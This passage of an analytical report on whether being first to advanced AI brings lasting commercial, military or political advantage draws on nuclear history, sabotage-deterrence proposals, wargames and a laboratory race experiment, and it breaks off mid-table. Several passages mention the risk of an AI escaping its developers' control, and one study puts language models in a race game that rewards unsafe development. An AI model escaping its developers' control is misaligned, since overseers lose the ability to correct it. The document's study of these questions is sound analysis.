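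None of these figures is audited, and they may not measure the same thing. Annualised revenue usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, which overstates what a fast-growing company took in over the past year. If monthly revenue rises steadily from $1 billion to $5 billion over a year, the company has annualised revenue of $60 billion but has taken in about $36 billion. Annual recurring revenue usually covers only subscriptions and contracts that customers are expected to renew. A change of definition might explain part of the jump in OpenAI's figure from $40 billion to $70 billion.

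Companies can also count sales through cloud providers in two ways. If a customer pays $100 and the provider keeps $25, the AI company can report either $100 or $75. Suppose half of Anthropic's sales went through providers that kept a quarter, and its $65 billion included their share. Without that share, its revenue would be about $57 billion. That is still well above OpenAI's August figure, so this accounting difference would not change which company was ahead in the summer, but it could easily do so when the figures are as close as they were in September.

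If Anthropic did move ahead, OpenAI's lead in revenue lasted about three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, somewhat shorter than the five-year median for Golder and Tellis's post-war pioneers. OpenAI may still have gained from being first. Its revenue grew more than sixfold while Anthropic was catching up, and we cannot know what it would have earned if another company had released a popular chatbot first.

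Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic also repeats the problem with Golder and Tellis's early leaders. We pick Anthropic because it succeeded, and many companies that followed OpenAI into the market did much worse. The comparison shows that a follower can overtake the pioneer, but not that the average follower does as well as the pioneer.

The answer also depends on how the market is defined. ChatGPT made OpenAI the leader in chatbots for the public, while Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and has been especially successful with tools for programmers. An analyst who treats these as separate markets could conclude that OpenAI still leads the one it pioneered and that Anthropic did well in another, which a comparison of total revenue can't confirm or rule out.

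### Has anything protected the first?

Switching costs seem low for many business customers. A programmer can often send the same request to a different company's model by changing a few lines of code, and many businesses use several models at once. Anthropic's growth is consistent with low switching costs, and it shows that OpenAI could not keep a competitor from winning new business. But it doesn't prove that customers left OpenAI. OpenAI's revenue roughly doubled between the end of 2025 and August 2026, so Anthropic probably got much of its growth from new customers and new uses. To measure switching costs, we would need to know how many existing customers moved and how much money and work the move took.

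Members of the public may be harder to win over, because they get used to a service and a chatbot that remembers their earlier conversations becomes more useful over time. Businesses could also find it harder to switch as they connect AI agents to their own records and software. An early lead in users could therefore be worth more in a few years than it has been so far.

A company with more users also collects more data about what people ask and which answers they like. This data does not seem to have been decisive, because OpenAI's models did not pull further ahead after 2022, and Anthropic and Google have both held first place on Epoch AI's index since then. User data may still help in ways that general tests don't capture, such as making a chatbot more pleasant to use. Followers can also get some of the benefit without the users by training on the leader's outputs.

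Scale is probably the strongest protection of the three. Revenue pays for computing power, and long contracts for chips and electricity can leave less for competitors. Montgomery and Lieberman described this kind of advantage as control of scarce assets. But a company can become large without being first. Google had enormous data centres before ChatGPT existed, and investors paid for Anthropic's computing power while its revenue was still small.

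Furman's examples of winner-take-most markets are search, led by Google, and social networking, led by Meta. UCLA Anderson Review counts both companies as followers. Social networks become more useful as more people join, which can keep the largest company ahead for years. This advantage goes to the company that grows largest, so an early entrant that misjudges what people want can lose to a later one. The effect is weaker for chatbots, because one person's chatbot does not become much more useful when a friend starts using it. If AI becomes a winner-take-most market, a company would have good reason to race for size, but it might not need to be the first to reach each new level of capability.

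## Turning an AI lead into military and political power

A company can use its sales and profits to measure what it gained from being first. A state also wants security and influence over other states, which are harder to measure. The closest precedent for the power that some people expect AGI to bring is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945.

### Four years with the only atomic bombs

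The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, 49 months later. For most of that time the United States had very few bombs. In *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), the historian David Alan Rosenberg counts two at the end of 1945, nine in July 1946, 13 in July 1947 and 50 in July 1948. Each weighed about 10,000 pounds, and 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. Through 1948, only about 30 American bombers could carry them, all based in New Mexico.

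American officers doubted that these bombs could win a war. In May 1949, a committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity. It did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

The United States got little of what it wanted from its atomic monopoly. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with at the London foreign ministers' meeting in September 1945, but the meeting ended without agreement. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled atomic energy everywhere, but the Soviet Union refused. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Stalin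 blockaded West Berlin that June. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but those aircraft were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. An airlift kept West Berlin supplied until Stalin lifted the blockade the following May.

The monopoly may also have prevented actions that we cannot observe because they never happened. The Soviet army did not attack Western Europe or shoot down the airlift's planes, perhaps partly because Stalin feared the bomb, but he had other reasons to avoid another war so soon after the last. Even the bomb's role in Japan's surrender is disputed, because the Soviet Union declared war on Japan in the same week that the bombs fell.

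Later threats by nuclear states had similarly mixed results. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied 210 military threats meant to make another state change its behaviour. About 20 per cent of the threats by nuclear states succeeded, compared with 32 per cent of those by other states. A nuclear state may get its way in the easy cases without making a threat, so the lower rate doesn't show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. Matthew Kroenig found that in crises between nuclear states, the side with more warheads won more often.

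Espionage shortened the American nuclear monopoly. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the American bomb project, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway judges that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this help. The monopoly would then have lasted six or seven years instead of four. Even with the design, Soviet engineers still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium.

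The American lead in nuclear capability lasted much longer than the monopoly. Norris and Kristensen (2010) estimate that the United States had about 2,400 warheads by 1955 and the Soviet Union about 200. The Soviet stockpile overtook the American one only in the late 1970s. The Soviet lag was therefore four years if measured to the first bomb, or about thirty if measured to an equal number of bombs.

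An AI leader might have a usable force sooner than the United States had a nuclear arsenal. American factories took years to make enough plutonium for 50 bombs, whereas a developer with enough chips can run thousands of copies of a finished model at once. This comparison doesn't establish how much those copies could do outside a computer.

### How soon the second state followed

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists the years in which countries acquired strategic technologies. The table below shows the first two states to acquire each one. Bostrom gives only years, so the lags in months are calculated from the dates of the events.

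| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | Under 1 month |
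| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | A year or less |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |

The median lag is less than a year, but it depends heavily on what counts as having the technology. The Soviet bomb of August 1953 got most of its energy from fission, and the first Soviet bomb of the modern two-stage type came in November 1955, three years after the American one. The American spaceflight of May 1961 lasted 15 minutes and did not reach orbit. The first American orbital flight with a person aboard came nine months later. If we date intercontinental missiles by the first successful long-range test instead of entry into service, the Soviet Union came first, by 15 months. Using these three alternative dates raises the median lag to about two years.

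The choice of technologies also makes followers look fast. The table covers only races that both superpowers finished. The Soviet Union never landed anyone on the Moon, so that race has no lag to count. The first American stealth aircraft entered service in 1983 and China's first stealth fighter in 2017, a lag of 34 years. In most of the listed races, the follower also knew that the technology was possible because the leader's success was public, whereas an AI developer could keep its best system secret.

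Bostrom uses these lags to judge whether one AI project could finish before its rivals begin. If AI went from roughly human level to superintelligence in days, almost any lag in the table would be long enough. If the change took a year or two, as in many of the forecasts discussed earlier, a second project with a typical lag would be partway through when the first finished.

### Money, organisation and skills

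Owning a technology first does not always bring military power. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that how fast an innovation spreads depends on how much it costs and how much a military has to reorganise to use it. If it mainly takes money, rich rivals can follow quickly. Britain's battleship *Dreadnought*, launched in 1906, made older battleships obsolete, including Britain's own, and Germany launched an equivalent two years later. An innovation that also needs new careers, training and command structures spreads more slowly, so the first force to reorganise keeps its advantage longer.

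The country that invents a technology may not be the one that gains the most military power from it. Britain had the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the Royal Air Force controlled naval aviation for most of the next two decades. By 1941, the Japanese and American navies were well ahead in using carriers.

Horowitz applied this theory to AI in 2018. He expects that if militaries use systems similar to commercial ones, AI will spread quickly and the leader's advantage will be short. Specialised military systems would be harder to copy. The theory also implies that a country with slightly worse models could gain a military advantage if its armed forces adapted faster.

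Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli expect longer leads because modern weapons are more complex. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they note that a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Engineers learn how to make that many parts work together by building and testing, and much of what they learn is never written down where a spy could steal it. Germany matched Britain's *Dreadnought* within a few years, but China, despite extensive espionage, had trouble with the engines and took more than a decade to field a rival to the American F-22 stealth fighter.

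By their argument, a lead in complicated weapons that use AI, such as coordinated fleets of drones, should last. The argument applies much less to the AI model itself, because a thief who copies a finished model gets a working product, including whatever its developers learned along the way. The model might even help the thief's engineers with the weapons.

Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about economic power, which later pays for military power. Ding argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity most benefit the country that spreads them through its whole economy, which usually takes decades. He attributes America's rise in the late 19th century less to invention than to having many ordinary mechanical engineers who could put new machinery to work. On this theory, being first to AGI would matter less than having enough people and firms able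 to use it.

People who accept Ding's criterion can still disagree about who is ahead. Ding has argued that China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues that China is probably spreading AI faster than the United States, because its models are cheap and it installs 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots. The robot installations show that Chinese factories automate readily, but most of these robots do not yet depend on advanced AI.

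The delays in all three theories come from officers who resist change, engineers who need experience and workers who need training. AI that could do most of these people's work would shorten the delays, but only for governments that allowed it to do that work.

### From faster research to a disarmed rival

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* describes how superintelligence could overcome all of these obstacles. In its scenario, the leader's automated researchers speed up military science and design new weapons, which robot factories build in huge numbers. The leader uses these weapons to destroy its rival's nuclear forces before the rival can catch up, after which the rival has no way to resist.

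The claim about research has some support. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would be over ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. This is informed opinion about a situation nobody has seen, but it suggests that the assumed speed-up is not a fringe view.

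If military research were ten times as fast as now, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace, short of the 20- to 30-year edge in Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison. For the same lead to equal even 20 years, research would have to be 40 times as fast as now.

The Gulf War coalition also had its weapons on the battlefield, with trained crews. A new weapon design has no effect in battle until someone builds and deploys it. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* points out that AGI is an information technology and must be integrated with other systems to have military effect. The atomic bomb project was one of the fastest weapons programmes in history, yet a year after the first test it had produced only nine bombs. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to remove this limit on production, but the factories have to multiply first. If physical capital doubled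 once a year just after AGI, as Davidson expected, a leader would add only about 41 per cent to its stock in six months.

Cyberattacks would be quicker because a leader could launch them as soon as its AI was good enough, without building factories. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes a possible "wonder weapon" that could override cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. Such an attack is the most plausible way for a lead of months to decide a war, but its success would depend on weaknesses in the enemy's networks that the attacker may not know about. A defender can also disconnect its most important systems or keep older equipment that does not need a network.

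### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Aschenbrenner's claim that an AI leader could disable a rival's nuclear forces has the least support. He expects better sensors to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones to sabotage them, and cheap interceptors to stop any missiles that remain. These technologies are possible, but he doesn't estimate how reliable they would be, and a leader attacking a nuclear power would need them to work almost perfectly.

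As an example with invented numbers, suppose the rival has six missile submarines at sea and the attacker's chance of destroying each one is independent of the others.

| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|
| 90% | 47% |
| 95% | 26% |
| 99% | 6% |
| 99.9% | 0.6% |

One surviving submarine could destroy several cities. The independence assumption also overstates the attacker's chances, because a new sensor that fails in one place may fail everywhere. If each submarine has a 99 per cent chance of being found when the sensor works, but there is a 10 per cent chance that it doesn't work at all, the chance of at least one surviving rises from 6 to about 15 per cent. The attacker could not learn whether the sensor works by rehearsing, because a full test on the rival's forces would be the attack itself.

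In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence. A defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, cut them off from outside networks or deliver them in unexpected ways. Even a country with an enormous lead in wealth and conventional arms therefore could not safely invade a nuclear rival. A Lawfare article goes further and calls nuclear deterrence, not AGI, the most important element of the race.

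Some analysts expect deterrence to weaken over a longer period. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. A country with better AI could then build enough hardware to make a strike on nuclear forces realistic, while a rival with weaker AI struggled to respond. If stopping an extra warhead now costs ten times as much as adding one, a tenfold saving for the leader alone would make the two costs equal. If the follower's costs later fell fivefold, stopping a warhead would cost five times as much as adding one.

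OpenAI gives a hypothetical example in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040, the technology would have advanced as much as it would in a century at today's pace, and submarines designed to stay hidden until late in this century might be easy to find. The example makes a good case that governments should plan for faster change, but a weaker case that a lead would be decisive, because the danger builds up over ten years. A rival six months behind would lag in sensing by five years of progress at today's pace, but it could use the same decade to develop quieter submarines or other deterrents.

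Rendall and colleagues add that we may be unable to judge what superintelligence could do. They compare someone speculating about its effect on nuclear deterrence to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to rule out that superintelligence could defeat deterrence, but it gives no reason to think that a lead of any particular number of months would be enough.

A leader could also gain a great deal without disarming its rivals. It could win a war over territory that a rival did not consider worth a nuclear exchange, or sell its allies better weapons. But if deterrence holds, the rival keeps its independence, and the first-mover advantage falls far short of a decisive strategic advantage.

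### Theft, sabotage and a lead that is too small

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any developer would get far enough ahead to gain power over its rivals. They imagine AI passing through numbered levels of capability. If each step is small, a developer might need to be at level 30 while its rival is at 15, and a lead of one or two levels would not be enough. Proponents of racing often assume instead that some level gives its owner power over everyone at the level below.

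Theft could keep a rival's AI capabilities close to the leader's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum refer to a scale of five security levels, the highest of which can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and that reaching level four or five would take much longer than a few months. The longer a leader stays ahead, the more chances a thief has. If a rival had a 5 per cent chance each month of stealing the leader's best model, it would have a 26 per cent chance of succeeding within six months and a 71 per cent chance within two years.

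A stolen AI model would help a follower more than the stolen bomb design helped the Soviet Union, because the follower could run it immediately. Theft would close the gap in models, but a follower with fewer chips would still do research more slowly.

The follower could also slow the leader through sabotage or an attack on its data centres. Theft and sabotage make a lead partly self-limiting, because rivals will try harder to end it the more decisive it looks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that these arguments are not conclusive. AI might improve a developer's security faster than it improves its rivals' attacks.

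They also consider the objection that an intelligence explosion could put a leader far ahead before anyone could react. They reply that a very fast explosion would make the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI, in which case no human would hold a decisive advantage. How much this lowers the value of being first depends on the probability of losing control, which they do not estimate.

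To show what these doubts mean for a race, they use a table of payoffs in which each side gets 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because a decisive advantage is less likely than proponents think, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the rival does. However, racing still never does worse than holding back. Both give 3 if the rival holds back, and racing gives 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. A country would have a positive reason to hold back only if the payoff for racing alone were below 3. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers, but their conclusion would fail if that payoff were even slightly above 3.

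Rendall and colleagues are not an independent check on this argument, since two of the three also wrote the earlier paper. They add the problem of slow deployment, citing sceptics who point out that even a brilliant idea must go through procurement and production before it changes anything. This delay limits the leader most when its lead is short. If a new weapon takes two years to build and deploy and the follower gets the same AI six months later than the leader, the leader has the weapon to itself for only about six months.

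### Preventive attack

A state that expects to lose a race permanently may prefer to fight before it has lost. Rendall and colleagues criticise Aschenbrenner for assuming that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without starting a preventive war. His plan then requires the United States either to intimidate China into accepting its safety rules or to disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses.

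Rendall and colleagues nevertheless give several reasons to doubt that such a war would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's AI programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. There is some precedent for restraint. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 but decided against it. Israel did bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

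The decision would change if leaders came to believe, rightly or wrongly, that a rival was about to gain complete dominance. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival's AGI will bring dominance, considers that dominance half as bad as a nuclear war, and is sure that an attack would prevent it. The government would then attack if it put the risk of nuclear war below 10 per cent. If it thought the chance of dominance was 80 per cent, it would accept a risk of up to 40 per cent. Rendall and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI was visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

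In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three ways a leader can try to prevent an attack: protecting or hiding AI facilities so that an attack would fail, threatening retaliation, and offering the rival something that makes peace more attractive. Such an offer could be a promise to share AGI's benefits, which would reduce the advantage of being first but make the leader more likely to survive to enjoy what remained. Retaliation is harder to threaten against covert sabotage, because the victim may not be able to prove who did it.

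### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using the threat of sabotage to keep AI competition between states stable. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state made a dangerous bid for superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project. They could start with espionage and covert sabotage, then move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Since each state would expect this, none would make the attempt. If deterrence worked, a lead in AI would be much less useful for gaining dominance, because rivals could stop the leader before it reached superintelligence.

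A state with nuclear weapons can wait until an enemy attacks and then retaliate, but under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state has to recognise the danger and act before its rival finishes developing its AI system, since afterwards it may be too late.

The closer the leader is to finishing, the more of its computing power a saboteur must destroy to erase its lead. Suppose progress is proportional to computing power, the leader cannot replace what it loses, and the follower is six months behind. The follower must then destroy a fifth of the leader's computing power if the leader has 24 months of work left, half if it has six months left, and two-thirds if it has three. This share is the lead divided by the sum of the lead and the leader's remaining time. A follower that waits for clear evidence therefore needs a much larger and more visible attack than one that acts early on weak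 evidence.

Past sabotage has rarely been that effective. The Stuxnet virus, which many researchers attribute to the United States and Israel, probably destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2009, and Iran replaced them within months. If a leader with 24 months of work left permanently lost a tenth of its computing power to an attack, it would finish less than three months late.

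Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think MAIM is worth studying, mainly because it could allow more time for safety work, but they give several reasons it might fail. Better algorithms and chips would keep shrinking the data centre needed, so a regime that relied on finding large ones could only be temporary. AI may also make the leading projects resistant to hacking, which would leave missile strikes as the only threat. A mistaken report about what was inside one building could then start a war between nuclear powers. The arrangement also works only if governments already agree that superintelligence is dangerous or decisive, and each knows that the others will act on that belief.

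Wildeford and Delaney (2025) also criticise the proposal, arguing in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails. David Abecassis (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts the general approach but thinks the proposal needs changes to meet the usual conditions for deterrence. Much of this disagreement is about facts that governments could investigate, such as how well a data centre withstands attack and how quickly its owner could replace the chips. Governments would probably keep the answers secret, which would make the threat of sabotage harder to believe.

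Monitoring is also difficult. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. To tell them apart, an inspector would need access to a country's military and commercial secrets. MAIM requires less detailed information than a treaty, since a saboteur could attack the largest data centres, but this would make ordinary commercial AI a target too.

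### Five ways to gain or lose power

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), considers what would follow if the United States or China reached AGI first. The author, Jacob Stokes, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and describes the analysis as informed speculation. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically lead to dominance. A state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do at a lower cost than the alternatives, which might sometimes be impossible.

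The report describes five ways AGI could change the balance of power: it could raise economic growth and productive capacity, give one state more influence over the world's information, create new military capabilities, escape its developers' control, or have wider political effects. Most estimates of first-mover advantage include only economic growth and military capabilities.

The other three could easily favour the second state. If the leader loses control of its AI, a follower that waited may suffer less, unless the damage spreads to everyone. Politically, a leader that automated work quickly might face mass unemployment and unrest before its rival did, and Stokes recommends programmes to cushion such effects. In information, the state whose models most people use could gain influence even if its best model came second. Stokes therefore recommends that the United States offer other countries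 AI that is compatible with democracy and does not restrict their choices unnecessarily.

Fearon also worries that AGI could help small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or run campaigns to undermine a society from within. Being first would not protect a leader from these attacks if its technology spread to such groups. Preventing that spread could improve security more than staying ahead of another state would, though both aims would require some of the same measures against theft.

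Stokes also recommends that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, and run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China. Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026) describes the report's range of increasingly risky options, from diplomacy and faster American development to espionage, cyber operations and military action. If the United States would respond to a Chinese lead in these ways, an estimate of the American advantage should allow for China doing the same in response to an American lead.

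The value of each option depends on when a government uses it. Stokes divides the race into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. A first-mover advantage has to come from the third phase itself or from gains the leader makes during it that its rival cannot later undo. If that phase lasts six months, the leader has that long to gain allies, customers or military positions that it can keep.

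The leader might not recognise this phase in time to use it. Stokes warns that the phases could blur together if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe it from outside. Il Quotidiano del Sud reports that finding the chips, data centres, electricity and skilled staff behind an AGI project would not prove to American intelligence that a secret programme exists, because these are mostly civilian or dual-use. China is also investing heavily in AI for robots, which some researchers think could lead to AGI by a different route from the one American companies are taking. A government watching for Chinese laboratories that resemble American ones could miss AGI developed this way.

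## What decision-makers believe about the advantage

In the race models described earlier, each competitor knows how much more it will gain by coming first than second. Real leaders have to act on a guess. To predict how hard a country will race, we therefore need to estimate how large its leaders believe the advantage is, which can be very different from its actual size.

A government that overestimates W can start a race. In the earlier example of two evenly matched competitors, with a disaster as bad as victory is good, rushing against a cautious rival was worthwhile only if W was above 0.7. Suppose W is really 0.4 but one government believes it is 0.8. It rushes, expecting to be better off by 2 per cent of the winner's payoff, but is actually worse off by 6 per cent. If the risk depends on who wins, its rival's threshold then falls to about 0.33, so the rival should rush too, even if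 it knows that W is 0.4. Each side's decision also depends on what it thinks the other believes.

Abraham and colleagues built their RAND model around the "perceived benefits" of being first and the perceived risks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also writing for RAND, argue that an all-out race in the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage would endanger American security. They propose making the country's AI industry and defences resilient enough to cope with a rival's AI, which would also make coming second less damaging.

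Decision-makers could be wrong to believe that a temporary lead in speed becomes a permanent strategic position, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the "durable lead assumption". The paper points out that the United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure, and nearly 12 times its private AI investment in 2024, without gaining a lasting lead in capability. This is good evidence about AI so far, but not about AI that speeds up AI research.

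### Asking experts

The most direct way to measure a belief is to ask people about it, and expert elicitation is a structured way of asking specialists for numbers, usually probabilities. There seems to be no adequate published survey on how much a lead in AI is worth or how long it lasts. The large surveys are mostly about when AI will reach a given level of capability and how it will affect society.

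The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 350 experts about AI and the global order in 2035. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report that almost all of them thought governments were failing to keep pace and AI laboratories were already gaining power relative to the public sector. This view is about companies and governments, so we can't infer from it what the first country to reach AGI would gain over the second.

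Even a survey with the right question would be subject to known biases. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field, and that different wordings of a question produce substantially different answers. Opinions also change quickly. AI researchers' median estimate of the year by which human-level AI was 50% likely moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a similar survey a year later.

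Forecasts of AI progress can be checked against later results. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete tasks that take humans 3.4 hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and on 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Nobody will be able to check a forecast of the advantage from AGI this way until someone has AGI.

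Hill and Stein's survey of biologists is a better model for a study of AI. It found that the biologists greatly overestimated what they would lose by coming second. A survey of officials could ask what their country would lose by reaching a clearly defined AGI six months after a rival, and how long the gap would last. It would have to include people who influence the decision, and randomly vary the wording to see how much it affected the answers. The officials might not have an answer ready, as Qian found in Washington.

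### Playing out a race

Simulation games put people in a leader's position and record what they do. According to Girven, RAND has run 52 exercises, each using one of nine AGI crisis scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders as players. Each exercise lasts two hours, and together they total more than 1,400 player hours, which implies about 13 players per exercise.

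*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which players advise the American president. The players first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have passed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for help.

Players who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would require bypassing normal government procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it. The players also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last.

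This is the clearest evidence that beliefs about the advantage affect the policies people recommend. However, the players already held their beliefs when they arrived. Someone who already distrusts China may both expect a large advantage and favour an aggressive response, without the first causing the second. To test whether the belief causes the response, the organisers could give randomly chosen groups different intelligence reports about how long the advantage would last.

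*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between 2020 and 2024. Two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects. It can keep these choices secret.

In the games, several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn, which the researchers describe as "winners take all rather than winner takes all". Theft of models or research secrets was one of the most common events. Races often split the players into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate.

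We can't use these results to estimate real payoffs, because the game's designers decided what counted as victory. They also influenced how close the race would be. A facilitator could help teams that were behind by announcing an important discovery to everyone, and a roll of the dice usually decided whether the final AI was safe, so a tie in the game is weak evidence of how likely a tie is in reality.

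The players were not typical decision-makers either. Most groups found the game through word of mouth, and they usually had 8 to 12 players. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. At least 39 of the 43 games included some players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. This makes their moves better informed, but people who chose to spend a day on AI risk may be more worried about it than a president would be. The 43 games were also not independent tests, because the same three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They had filled in records for only 17 of the games.

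Games are more useful for finding moves missing from a model. A modeller who assumed that the loser accepts defeat would learn from Intelligence Rising to include sabotage and war.

### People in a laboratory race

A laboratory experiment lacks most of this realism but can control what the players win. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) adapts the race model of Han and colleagues into an online game for pairs of people. Each person plays a company and chooses between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moves the company one step forward and Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps. The race lasts at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

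Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, or 50 each if they tie. Each round also pays a few points, with Unsafe always paying more:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| You play Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| You play Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

At the end of the race, a winner may suffer a setback and lose everything, with a probability that depends on how often it chose Unsafe. For a winner that chose Unsafe every time, the probability was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The loser keeps its round payments and faces no risk.

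The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. They had announced in advance that they expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They found no such difference, and both groups chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time after the first round. People's willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices either.

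A third group with a 10 per cent maximum risk chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, significantly more often than the other groups. But the researchers added this group months later, after seeing the first results. About 69 per cent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the group with a 60 per cent maximum risk.

Many players took far more risk than they needed to. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 per cent, the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A player who always plays Unsafe wins the race but keeps the winnings only one time in ten, and so averages about 12 points. A player who plays Unsafe just once also wins, with a 10 per cent risk, and averages about 99 points. Real players don't know what their rival will do, but the example shows how much an unnecessarily large lead can reduce a player's expected points.

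The strongest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found in the data was that people responded to their rivals. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. This fits the idea that one reckless competitor can set off a race. But the two players influence each other throughout, so the figure doesn't show how much one player's choice caused the other's.

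The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the most detailed analysis, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both sides had just played Safe, but this result was barely statistically significant. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was the opposite. A new experiment designed to test the effect of falling behind is needed.

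Every player competed for the same prize of 100 points, worth £2, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a larger or smaller first-mover advantage. In a follow-up, researchers could give the loser 0, 50 or 90 points. They could also ask players what they expected second place to pay, and check whether those who expected less raced harder.

### The same race with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues put language models in the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), with the same prize and the same steps for Safe and Unsafe. They compared seven models with the human players over the first five rounds, and sorted complete games into four patterns found among the people, such as starting cautiously or starting aggressively and then copying the rival. The table covers six of the models.

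| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Share of players in the group's most common pattern |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 50% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 99% |
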